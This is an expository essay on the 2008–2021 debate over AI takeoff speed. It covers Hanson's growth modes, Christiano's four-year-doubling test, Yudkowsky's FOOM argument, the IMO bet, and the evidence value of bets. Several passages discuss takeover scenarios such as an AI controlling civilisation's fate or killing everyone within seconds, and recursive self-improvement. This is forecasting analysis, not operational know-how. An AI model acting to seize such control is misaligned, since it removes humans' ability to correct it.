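# Checkable predictions and bets in the debate over AI takeoff, 2008 to 2021

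## What takeoff models are, and what makes a prediction checkable

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff model describes how long that period will last, what will drive it, and what the world will look like when it starts. From 2008 to 2021, a few writers, chiefly the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argued in public about which model to believe. None of them could observe a takeoff, but they could ask each other what their models implied about the next few years and offer to bet on the answers.

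*AI Takeoff*, an entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the argument, defines the end of takeoff as the point when an AI can control the fate of civilisation. The speed of takeoff therefore matters, because people would have some time to correct a mistake if it lasted ten years but none if it lasted a weekend.

### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast takeoff (also called a hard takeoff or FOOM) lasts hours to months, with little economic transformation beforehand. A slow (or soft) takeoff comes after years in which weaker AI systems have had large and growing effects on the economy. People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one mostly agree that AI will end up enormously powerful, but they disagree about what happens before that.

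The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model Alexander was describing, expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Most people would call this fast, but it counts as slow here because the economy would be visibly changing for years before the takeoff ended.

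Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* used growth in world output to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. He predicted a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the world's total economic output in a year. At 3% annual growth, it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% annual growth, which the world economy has never come near, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

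Christiano's test does not always match the ordinary meanings of "slow" and "fast". Suppose output grew by 3, 3, 10 and 30% in four successive years and then doubled in the fifth. The first four years compound to about 52%, well short of a doubling, so the test would class this as a fast takeoff, even though two years of extraordinary growth would have given warning.

The essay also described how a fast takeoff would look from the outside, with growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky disagreed that this described his view. In a chat recording his comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no stage of 3,000% growth. He was still willing to use the essay's test if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first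 one-year doubling. On that reading, he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first. He and Christiano therefore agreed on what the test meant and gave opposite answers to it, which most participants in the debate did not do.

Much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the idea, which is older than the debate, to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine and set off an "intelligence explosion".

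In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) used a bond to explain how AI self-improvement could accelerate. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount each year, so the total collected after time t is y = mt, where m is the rate of return. An investor who reinvests the interest has holdings that grow in proportion to their size, so dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt). At 7%, the first investor has collected 3.5 times the original stake after fifty years, while the second holds about 33 times the stake. Yudkowsky claimed that human researchers improving AI resemble the first investor, and an AI that rewrites its own thinking resembles the second. He expected such a process either to peter out quickly or to accelerate explosively, which he called going "FOOM", because a smooth course between the two would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

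A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates fast from slow. The reader was right about the equation, which describes compound growth whether y doubles every four years (m = 0.17 per year) or every year (m = 0.69). Yudkowsky did not claim to know m, and wrote in the same post that he did not believe mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, so he would stick to qualitative predictions.

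Forethought uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases in which humans still do almost all of the work of improving AI. In that sense, a slow takeoff also involves plenty of it. The two sides disagree about how strong the feedback is before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the economy.

### The participants and the dates

Hanson, an associate professor of economics at George Mason University during these years, looked to the history of growth for guidance. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he wrote that the overall growth rate has made only three large, sudden and lasting jumps in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that these give a weak but useful starting estimate for what AI might do. Christiano, who by 2021 worked at the Alignment Research Center, a research group concerned with keeping AI under human control,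 took up the gradualist side a decade after Hanson. Both held the trend-extrapolation view, that the best forecasts of AI come from measured trends and from the way past technologies developed. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, held the causal-model view, that the better guide is an account of what intelligence is and how it feeds back on itself.

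Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, from June to December 2008, mostly in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an electronic book, collects the posts and opens with one by Hanson from 12 November. In it, Hanson describes an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools in private until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The post *Hard Takeoff* followed on 2 December.

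In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever moved first in an intelligence explosion would soon control a far larger share of the new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, reports that Yudkowsky led the vote 45 to 40 beforehand and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson claimed a win, in quotation marks, but added that it probably showed little, since contrarians usually win such debates. That seems right, because the votes measured persuasion and the audience had no way of knowing which speaker was right about the 2030s.

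Yudkowsky's next long statement was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a 93-page technical report that MIRI released that April. It proposed expressing the dispute as curves that show how much extra ability a given investment in thinking produces. Each side could then state formally which assumptions it thought history had ruled out. This would have been a real test, but of retrodiction, which means fitting a theory to events already known. Retrodiction is easier than prediction because the theorist has seen the outcomes.

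Christiano posted *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote objections to it paragraph by paragraph, and the two then argued directly. Their exchange was one of a series of chats that ran from September to late November 2021. Other researchers joined in, including Carl Shulman, who had written a guest post in the 2008 debate, and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. MIRI published the logs almost unedited as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to its index, Christiano thought the technology for general AI essentially existed already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and needed steady scaling up over the coming decades, while Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build general AI and its arrival would probably be a surprise.

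*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) records the one clear bet to come out of the debate. The bet was on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils.

### Events, dates, odds and bits

A checkable prediction has four parts: an event, a date by which it must happen, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether it did. Everyday claims about the future usually lack at least two of these. "Driverless lorries are coming to Europe soon", for example, names no event that could fail to occur. Turning such a claim into one with an agreed measurement and deadline is called operationalisation, and most of the work is in writing the rule. The claim about lorries could become "before 1 January 2030, a lorry will carry freight from Lisbon to Warsaw with no human driving". The people betting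 on it would still have to decide whether two minutes of remote steering at a roadworks counts as human driving, and who checks the logs. Even people who have the same expectations about lorries can disagree on these details, and when their expectations differ, the details they agree on may settle the bet in advance.

Christiano's four-year doubling is a good definition, but by this standard it is an incomplete prediction because it has no date. It does have an event and something close to a rule. A slow takeoff could prove him right before it ended, once a four-year doubling was complete. A fast takeoff would prove him wrong only when the one-year doubling arrived, and Yudkowsky expected that nobody would be alive by then to settle a bet.

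Suppose Anna and Ben both accept the lorry prediction and its small print. Anna gives it a probability of 40% (odds of 2:3 in favour) and Ben gives it 10% (1:9). Both would expect to profit from a bet priced anywhere between those probabilities. At a price of 25%, Anna puts up €25 and Ben puts up €75. Anna takes the full €100 if the prediction comes true, and Ben takes it otherwise. By Anna's estimate, she has a 40% chance of gaining €75 and a 60% chance of losing €25, for an average gain of €15. By Ben's estimate, he has a 90% chance of gaining €25 and a 10% chance of losing €75, which is also an average gain of €15.

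What a third person can learn from the bet matters more than the money. Suppose an onlooker, Clara, thinks Anna's and Ben's models of the world are equally likely to be right, so her odds are 1:1. Anna gave the lorry a 40% chance of reaching Warsaw in time, and Ben gave it 10%. If it arrives in time, Clara divides 40% by 10% to get the likelihood ratio, 4, and multiplies her old odds by it. She now favours Anna's model at 4:1. If the lorry misses the deadline, she divides the 90% chance Ben gave that outcome by Anna's 60%. The ratio is 1.5, so she favours Ben's model at 3:2. The same method works from any starting odds. Someone who began at 4:1 against Anna's model would be at even odds after an on-time delivery.

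Likelihood ratios multiply, so it is convenient to take their logarithms and add them. A bit of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so one bit doubles the odds in favour of a view. Delivery would give Anna two bits. Failure would give Ben only about 0.58 bits, because it is the less surprising result. Clara can work out how much she should expect to learn from the bet before the outcome is known. On average, it will move her towards Anna by about 0.45 bits if Anna's probability is correct, or towards Ben by about 0.33 bits if Ben's is. She would need about fifteen to twenty separate questions of this kind to reach odds of 100:1 in favour of one of them, which takes 6.6 bits.

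Evidence builds up faster when the two forecasts are further apart. A delivery would have yielded 0.14 bits of evidence if they had said 55% and 50%, but more than five bits if they had said 50% and 1%. The total is evidence about their theories only to the extent that the forecasts follow from those theories. If Anna's 40% came from a hunch about European road regulation, her win would support that hunch, and Clara should barely change her model of AI.

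When Anna and Ben give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1. The outcome then provides no evidence about which of them is right, and there are no odds at which both would bet, however much they disagree about everything else. Different models of takeoff can easily make the same prediction in this way. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. Someone who expects a slow takeoff to begin in ten years also expects next year's growth to be about 3%. A decade of GDP figures could therefore provide no evidence about which of them is right.

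World output is only one measure, though, and it lags because a technology has to spread through factories and offices before it affects output. A theory of intelligence good enough to predict the end of takeoff might also be expected to have implications for earlier events, such as which tasks AI masters first, whether its abilities improve gradually or suddenly, and how much money companies make from it before it can do everything. Each time Hanson, Yudkowsky or Christiano asked one of the others for a prediction, they were arguing about whether a theory must have such implications, and whether two models that disagree about the end must also disagree about next year.

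## The case for extrapolating trends and demanding near-term predictions

Hanson and Christiano both thought that a theory of takeoff should have consequences for ordinary events. Hanson thought that people can test a concept only where they have plenty of data, and that a concept that has never proved useful there deserves little trust when applied to the distant future. Christiano thought that competition makes technology improve in small steps, and that this should be true next year as well as just before takeoff.

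### Testing concepts on familiar cases

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that nothing in history resembled self-improving AI closely enough to forecast it by comparison. Hanson replied in a post of 19 November that all forecasting relies on abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest, and that different abstractions suit different purposes. You need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture matter only if you want to hang it on a wall. By the same reasoning, an AI could differ from a steam engine in almost every detail and still share the features that determine how fast an economy grows. Hanson took his abstractions from research on innovation and economic growth because hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data.

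Two weeks later Hanson summarized the rule as "test near, apply far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts, could predict the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on questions that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Likewise, he said, an astronomer who explains the great voids in the universe by a new kind of matter should first look for some of it nearby. Hanson complained that inventing new theories is far too easy, and that Yudkowsky was asking people to apply untested ones to the hardest case.

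Yudkowsky asked how the rule would have coped with the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers of the Earth before humans might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. The concession matters because Yudkowsky thought AI would be at least as unusual. But it does not make an untested theory more reliable. Observers with no useful nearby evidence should have been unsure about everything that came next, including a fast takeoff.

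### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson applied this approach to AI in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post. An outside view starts from the statistics of similar past cases, while an inside view works through the details of the case at hand. Hanson thought that nearly everyone writing about a coming "singularity" took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors pile up in detailed reasoning. He used "singularity" to mean a sudden jump to a faster rate of growth, and he took earlier jumps as the similar past cases.

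He gave the numbers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article published that same month. For the earliest era he used population instead of output. It grew from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million modern humans in roughly two million years, or almost nine doublings.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
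| Farming | about 900 years | 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

If the next transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold and the economy would double every week to every month. There would be little notice, because even if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. He estimated the date by counting how many times the economy doubles in each era. If the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as earlier eras did, the next transition is already overdue. If it lasts for 16, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the transition should come by about 2075. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human mental work, probably computer emulations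 of human brains.

The article's figures are a month and a week, but dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives three months and three weeks. The published figures fit better with a starting point of 6.3 years, the industrial doubling time in the model Hanson preferred in an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000).

Hanson therefore also expected a very abrupt change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would benefit from it. In the blog post he argued that each transition had given early adopters a smaller advantage over everyone else than the one before. He suggested three reasons: fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, ideas spread more easily to people who did not invent them, and economies depend on each other more. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western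 Europe. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

Hanson did not claim much certainty. In *Parsing The Parable*, a follow-up post, he wrote that inside and outside views are typically about equally valuable, and that his own outside view did not trump anyone's inside view. The printed article opened with a forecast, introduced by "I expect", of an upheaval greater than the industrial one, but he complained on his blog that his last draft had said only that this "may" happen.

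### What could be checked, and when

The 1998 paper has more to test than the magazine article because it fits explicit curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One version adds four exponential curves. The version Hanson preferred uses three, and combines an old mode x with a new mode y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). A larger a makes the change between modes more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. On that estimate, the change to industry was still under way in 2000, and the industrial mode would not outweigh the older one until 2020.

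This implies a growth rate that anyone could check within twenty years. When the two modes are equal, the formula makes total output grow at the average of their separate rates. Farming's rate is almost zero and industry's, with its 6.3-year doubling time, is about 11% a year, so the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year by 2020. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is 3.7% a year. The preferred version's rate was therefore too high, as was the 4.7% or so implied by the version with four curves.

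Hanson also tested both versions himself by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to project the next century's growth. The sum of four curves gave 35-fold growth, compared with the actual 37-fold. The preferred version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the crossover to industry at 2060. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates. Even the good result is partly retrodiction, since he already knew about the twentieth century's growth when he chose what kind of curve to fit.

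The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but their predictions for the next mode differ widely. The preferred version gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, while the other gives anything from under three weeks to four years. Their dates for the transition range from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, Hanson had suggested that the transition might come "within the next 50 years or so", and the paper allowed up to a century.

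The main forecast may therefore not be testable until 2048 or 2100, and Hanson attached no probability to it. His claim about inequality, the one that separates him from Yudkowsky, can be checked only once the transition has begun. Hanson followed his own rule by using concepts that had worked on ordinary data. But those data include only two or three transitions, which limits what a forecaster can learn from them.

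### Christiano's argument from competition

Christiano's version of the trend view depends on what happens when many people try to make money from the same technology, and does not need a theory of all human history. In a September 2021 chat between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described their disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". A new invention may be a big surprise, but it usually starts as a poor prototype that few people care about, so it has little effect. As it becomes more useful, more money and more people go into improving it. They find the large, easy gains first, and later progress comes in smaller, more predictable steps. By the time a technology is important enough to transform the economy, it has usually been an industry for years.

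Applied to AI, the argument implies that before anyone builds a system that can transform the world, people will already be using an almost equally useful one on a large scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano as saying he expects AI that can produce 50% annual growth to come before AI that can produce 100%, probably by years.

In a 2021 comment thread, he wrote that he would not be very surprised if a company spent $1 billion a year on a technology for some time and then went from no profit to $1 billion a year. He found it much harder to believe that someone would spend $1 billion and then take in $100 billion a year, or spend $100 million and take over the world. Returns that large should already have attracted far more money from other investors, and someone should already have been selling a worse version of the technology.

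Nuclear weapons were the hardest case for Christiano, who called them the outer limit of what looked plausible. He pointed out that even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane as another example. Christiano answered that aeroplanes had to improve a great deal before they mattered, and that an aeroplane industry developed in the meantime.

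Yudkowsky also doubted that competition smooths progress this well. That week, financial markets were falling sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He asked why investors in AI should see its value early enough to make progress gradual if traders in such a crowded market could react so late. This is a fair objection to any claim that competition must produce smooth curves. It gives less support to a fast takeoff, which would require investors to keep missing an opportunity worth many times what they spent until the end.

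The disagreement became clearest when Ajeya Cotra asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how long an AI would take to go from subhuman to superhuman, on a scale from two hours to two years. Christiano all but ruled out two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would come first. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but not that the slower AI would clearly arrive more than two years before the faster one. It would need that lead to finish its takeoff before anyone could build the faster one. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so the gap would then be about thirteen years.

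### The demand for forecasts

Because Christiano's argument applies to any well-funded technology, he believed it should help him forecast AI in the near term. He asked Yudkowsky for a "before-end-of-days prediction" about how AI would differ from earlier technologies. Yudkowsky had said that real events, such as the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, kept surprising gradualists. Christiano replied in the comment thread that Yudkowsky should then be able to name a forecast on which gradualists were about to be surprised again, and he offered to bet on "literally anything at all". He added that if they turned out to agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky should not later count those years as evidence for his own view.

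Christiano then listed six areas in which he expected to make the better forecasts:

1. **Trend breaks.** He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and suggested picking some trends and estimating the probability of a break in each.
2. **Where breaks happen.** He thought Yudkowsky misjudged which fields are prone to them, and so would be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.
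3. **Profits.** He expected almost all AI profits to come from areas that had made almost as much in recent years.
4. **Scale.** He was more confident than Yudkowsky that AI would keep scaling up, and offered to bet on future spending, the size of particular laboratories, or the size of the field.
5. **DeepMind.** He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the company's lead and would therefore be wrong about where advances would come from.
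6. **Timelines.** He thought Yudkowsky expected powerful AI too soon in general, and would do worse once the two of them got down to concrete questions.

None of the items on the list is a checkable prediction, because the list gives no probabilities or deadlines. The items on spending and laboratory size would have been easy to make checkable. "Trend break" would have needed a definition that both men accepted, and a bet on timelines might take decades to settle. Still, the list committed Christiano to the claim that his general view would make him a better forecaster of ordinary events, and repeated losses would have been evidence against that claim.

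Yudkowsky did not accept that finding the disagreement was his job, and asked Christiano to write down his expectations for the next five years so that others could object or give him credit later. He also thought that both of them would forecast the near future by extrapolating straight-line trends wherever they could find them. Christiano's argument is strongest against someone who says that gradualists have a bad record, and much weaker against someone who says only that AI will behave like other technologies until it reaches some threshold.

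### How often technology jumps

Christiano also had some systematic evidence about how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, began collecting cases of sudden technological progress and added to them until 2021. Its researchers extended the past trend in a measure such as the longest bridge span, and expressed each jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken on that trend. They counted a jump as large if it exceeded a hundred years of progress, and as robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

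*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. In 48 other cases, the measure departed from its trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

The ten large cases were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. Many of them were jumps in measures that few people were trying to improve for their own sake. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the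 air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. How far it was ahead of trend also depends on the curve chosen, with a lead of about 400 years over a straight or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years over a trend that was itself accelerating.

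Thresholds explain some of the other jumps. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The first that could, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace noted that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump in the speed of weapons delivery. This should worry gradualists a little, because steady progress on one measure can produce a sudden change on another, which may be the measure that matters.

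The survey does not give a simple probability that AI progress will jump. About a third of the measures had at least one large, robust jump, but AI Impacts had deliberately looked for likely cases, so it treated its figures as a loose upper bound. Many of the trends also ran for centuries, which makes the rate per decade far lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and suggested that closer study would confirm about four as large and robust. The evidence from computing is thinner. Chess programs showed no jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, showed none either, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

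AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) found no compelling reason to think a large jump in progress was more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it called the question open.

### Whether bridges are evidence about minds

In a later chat with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned why such a survey should matter at all. He imagined two universes, one with an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person without enormous amounts of computing power, and one without it. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computation, so he saw no reason why bridges or ships should develop differently in the two universes.

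Yudkowsky agreed strongly. He compared the survey to trying to forecast the rise of humans by measuring how quickly earlier species adapted to new temperatures, or how high they could fly. Someone with those figures might have concluded that no animal was likely to leave the atmosphere.

Carl Shulman replied that the survey is evidence about how inventions are distributed. With thousands or millions of people looking for improvements, progress has mostly come from many modest discoveries, including in computer science. He accepted that AI might accelerate wildly once it started improving its own hardware and software. But a single algorithm that produced an unprecedented leap, with no weaker versions before it, would be a "separate, additional miracle" arriving at the same moment. He also pointed out that AI had been overtaking people at one task after another for decades. Shulman was arguing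 against the idea that takeoff will begin without warning, and his argument is compatible with a very rapid end to it.

Cotra defended the comparison on narrower grounds. She took the survey to measure how often someone finds a large improvement in a technology that already receives a lot of resources, so bridges and AI need have nothing else in common. The first flight at Kitty Hawk suddenly changed how high a powered aeroplane could fly, but hardly anyone had been working on that. Large numbers of people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and it did not fall suddenly. On Christiano's view, she said, AI had already had its Kitty Hawk moment, perhaps with AlexNet, and was now in the long period of investment that follows.

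The survey gives her some support. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 measures it classed as features of a product, such as size or speed, but in none of the six it classed as proxies for a product's overall performance. Six measures is a small sample, though, and AI researchers might still find a kind of improvement that bridge builders could not.

Bensinger answered that the quality of a first prototype depends on the physics of the particular technology. The first powered aeroplane was barely useful, while the first nuclear bomb used in war destroyed a city. He thought the history of other inventions should count for very little once people could examine the technology itself, by asking how much human intelligence had changed the world and how closely GPT-3's reasoning resembled a person's.

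## The case for causal models and for an end state easier to predict than the path

Bensinger advised examining the technology itself, the method Yudkowsky had defended since 2008. Yudkowsky thought that someone who understands what causes a trend can sometimes tell that it will break, even if they cannot say when or by how much.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky set out the method in *The Weak Inside View*, a post of 18 November 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Hanson had once suggested that they check whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his account of intelligence ought to produce numbers. He used to estimate when AI would arrive from Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but he stopped when he realised that the computing power an AI needs depends on how well it is designed.

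Yudkowsky argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could plot the course of the first Moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part precisely. The outside view, he said, works better for tasks that resemble many earlier ones and tempt people into optimism. In a later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he gave the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

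Yudkowsky thought neither method would work for self-improving AI, because the causes would be new. He recommended the "weak inside view" instead, in which the forecaster works out what the causes are and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, on questions where the support strongly favors one answer. For example, he would say that things should speed up at a certain point, but not that a doubling time should halve.

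Moore's Law was his main example. He would not have bet in 2008 against someone who extended it to 2015. But human engineers, thinking at human speed, had produced the trend, so he saw no reason for it to continue unchanged once machines a million times faster did the engineering. He expected progress to accelerate then, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if superintelligent engineers made slower progress than human ones. He could not say whether progress would stay exponential or shoot up to the limits of physics and stop.

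Hardly anyone would dispute that example. But the forecaster also has to judge when the support is lopsided, and the method had no track record showing how reliable those judgements were. Yudkowsky wondered how the method had done in the past when it conflicted with extrapolation, but could not think of a case.

One reader asked how someone who made no quantitative predictions could say that takeoff might last a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that it is hard to predict exactly where an asteroid will go, but easier to estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought a takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans was a similarly small target. A week sounds short to a person, but a 2 GHz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in that time. Neurons firing 100 times a second would need over 300,000 years for as many steps, though a brain partly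 compensates by doing a great deal in parallel.

Hanson compared this argument to a bad business plan. A start-up's founders try many models of demand and find that nearly all predict either very slow growth, which would lose the investors' million dollars, or very fast growth, which would earn billions. This does not make earning billions likely, since very few million-dollar investments have ever earned that much. Hanson was right that counting imaginable models does not give their probabilities, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect AI to be one of the rare cases.

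### Data that fit too many theories

Hanson's rule was to use only concepts that had already worked on familiar data. Yudkowsky replied in *Underconstrained Abstractions* (4 December 2008) that the same data usually fit several concepts, which give different forecasts only when conditions change. The history of Moore's Law, for example, could be explained by computing power growing with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking researchers do. These explanations give much the same forecast while the researchers are human. If the researchers run on the chips they design, only the last explanation implies that progress will speed up because they think faster.

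He also criticised a theory from growth economics in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 possible combinations of three, far more than anyone can explore. The theory's forecasts depend only on there being more ideas than people to explore them. Data that fit the forecasts would therefore support that assumption, but not the theory's account of where ideas come from.

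Even a correct trend can lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain and used the trend in hardware to predict when AI would arrive. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec's calculations implied that it should exist by about 2008. The supercomputers of 2008 were bigger than Moravec had expected, but no such AI existed.

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's growth modes on the grounds that people could find a precedent for any outcome afterwards. If one AI took off alone, they could compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy accelerated, to the invention of agriculture; and if nothing happened, they could compare the forecasts to the prophecies of Daniel. He called this "reference class tennis". This is a good objection to choosing a precedent after the event, but Hanson had chosen his in advance and published the doubling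 times that followed from it. Hanson also replied that he had engaged with the subject far beyond that one projection.

The two men came closer to a checkable prediction when Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half, and said it would be one or two bits of surprise. If the series did fail, the result would therefore favor someone who had been certain of failure over Hanson by at most two bits of evidence.

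Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's Law would have continued at the same pace if the computers of 1970 could already run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. Hanson pointed to a paper in which he had addressed the question with a simple standard growth model. Yudkowsky objected that its machine workers became cheaper over time but never faster. Hanson replied that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers, their training and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, because a hundred times as many researchers cannot do in one year what the original number could do in a hundred.

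Some arithmetic shows why Yudkowsky cared about speed. Suppose researchers run on computers, always the latest model, and computer speed doubles after every 18 months of research as the researchers experience it. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half. Ten doublings take just under three years, instead of 15 at the original pace, and any larger number would also take less than three. Yudkowsky's own version was the equation dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), also becomes infinite at a fixed date, C. He expected it to apply only for as long as chips could otherwise have kept improving exponentially.

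The result depends on everything speeding up together. If building factories and running experiments took a fixed nine months of each 18-month cycle, no doubling could take less than nine months. Growth would then approach twice its old rate. Hanson made the related point that Intel trades off its workers' speed against their pay and experience.

### How a small change can have a large effect

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence for a sudden jump was the human brain. By his figures, humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, split from them only a few million years ago, and have about four times their cranial volume. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans. The same brains later mastered chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, so a fairly small change in design had accompanied an enormous change in ability.

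In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008), Yudkowsky guessed at how this happened. Getting better at modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors model themselves, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Each improvement made the next one easier, so steady selection could produce what looks like a jump. He admitted that nobody could speak with authority on this, that it was a single case, and that evolution works very differently from human thought.

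Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers want useful systems, so they will look for general ability as soon as it is useful and should improve it more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that what evolution selected for makes no difference to which designs are possible. If adding a modest number of genes to a chimpanzee produces something that can go to the Moon, then steps of that kind exist, and AI researchers might take one. This seems right, but it leaves open whether they would take it before weaker designs had transformed the economy. The comparison may also overstate the brain's role. People tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours and no power stations, so accumulated culture must explain a large part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

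Yudkowsky's other example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. At each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 pm they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, which brought k to 1.0006, and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

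If a pile starts with 1,000 splitting atoms, the number splitting after n generations is 1,000 × k^n:

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 905 | 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | about 22 million |

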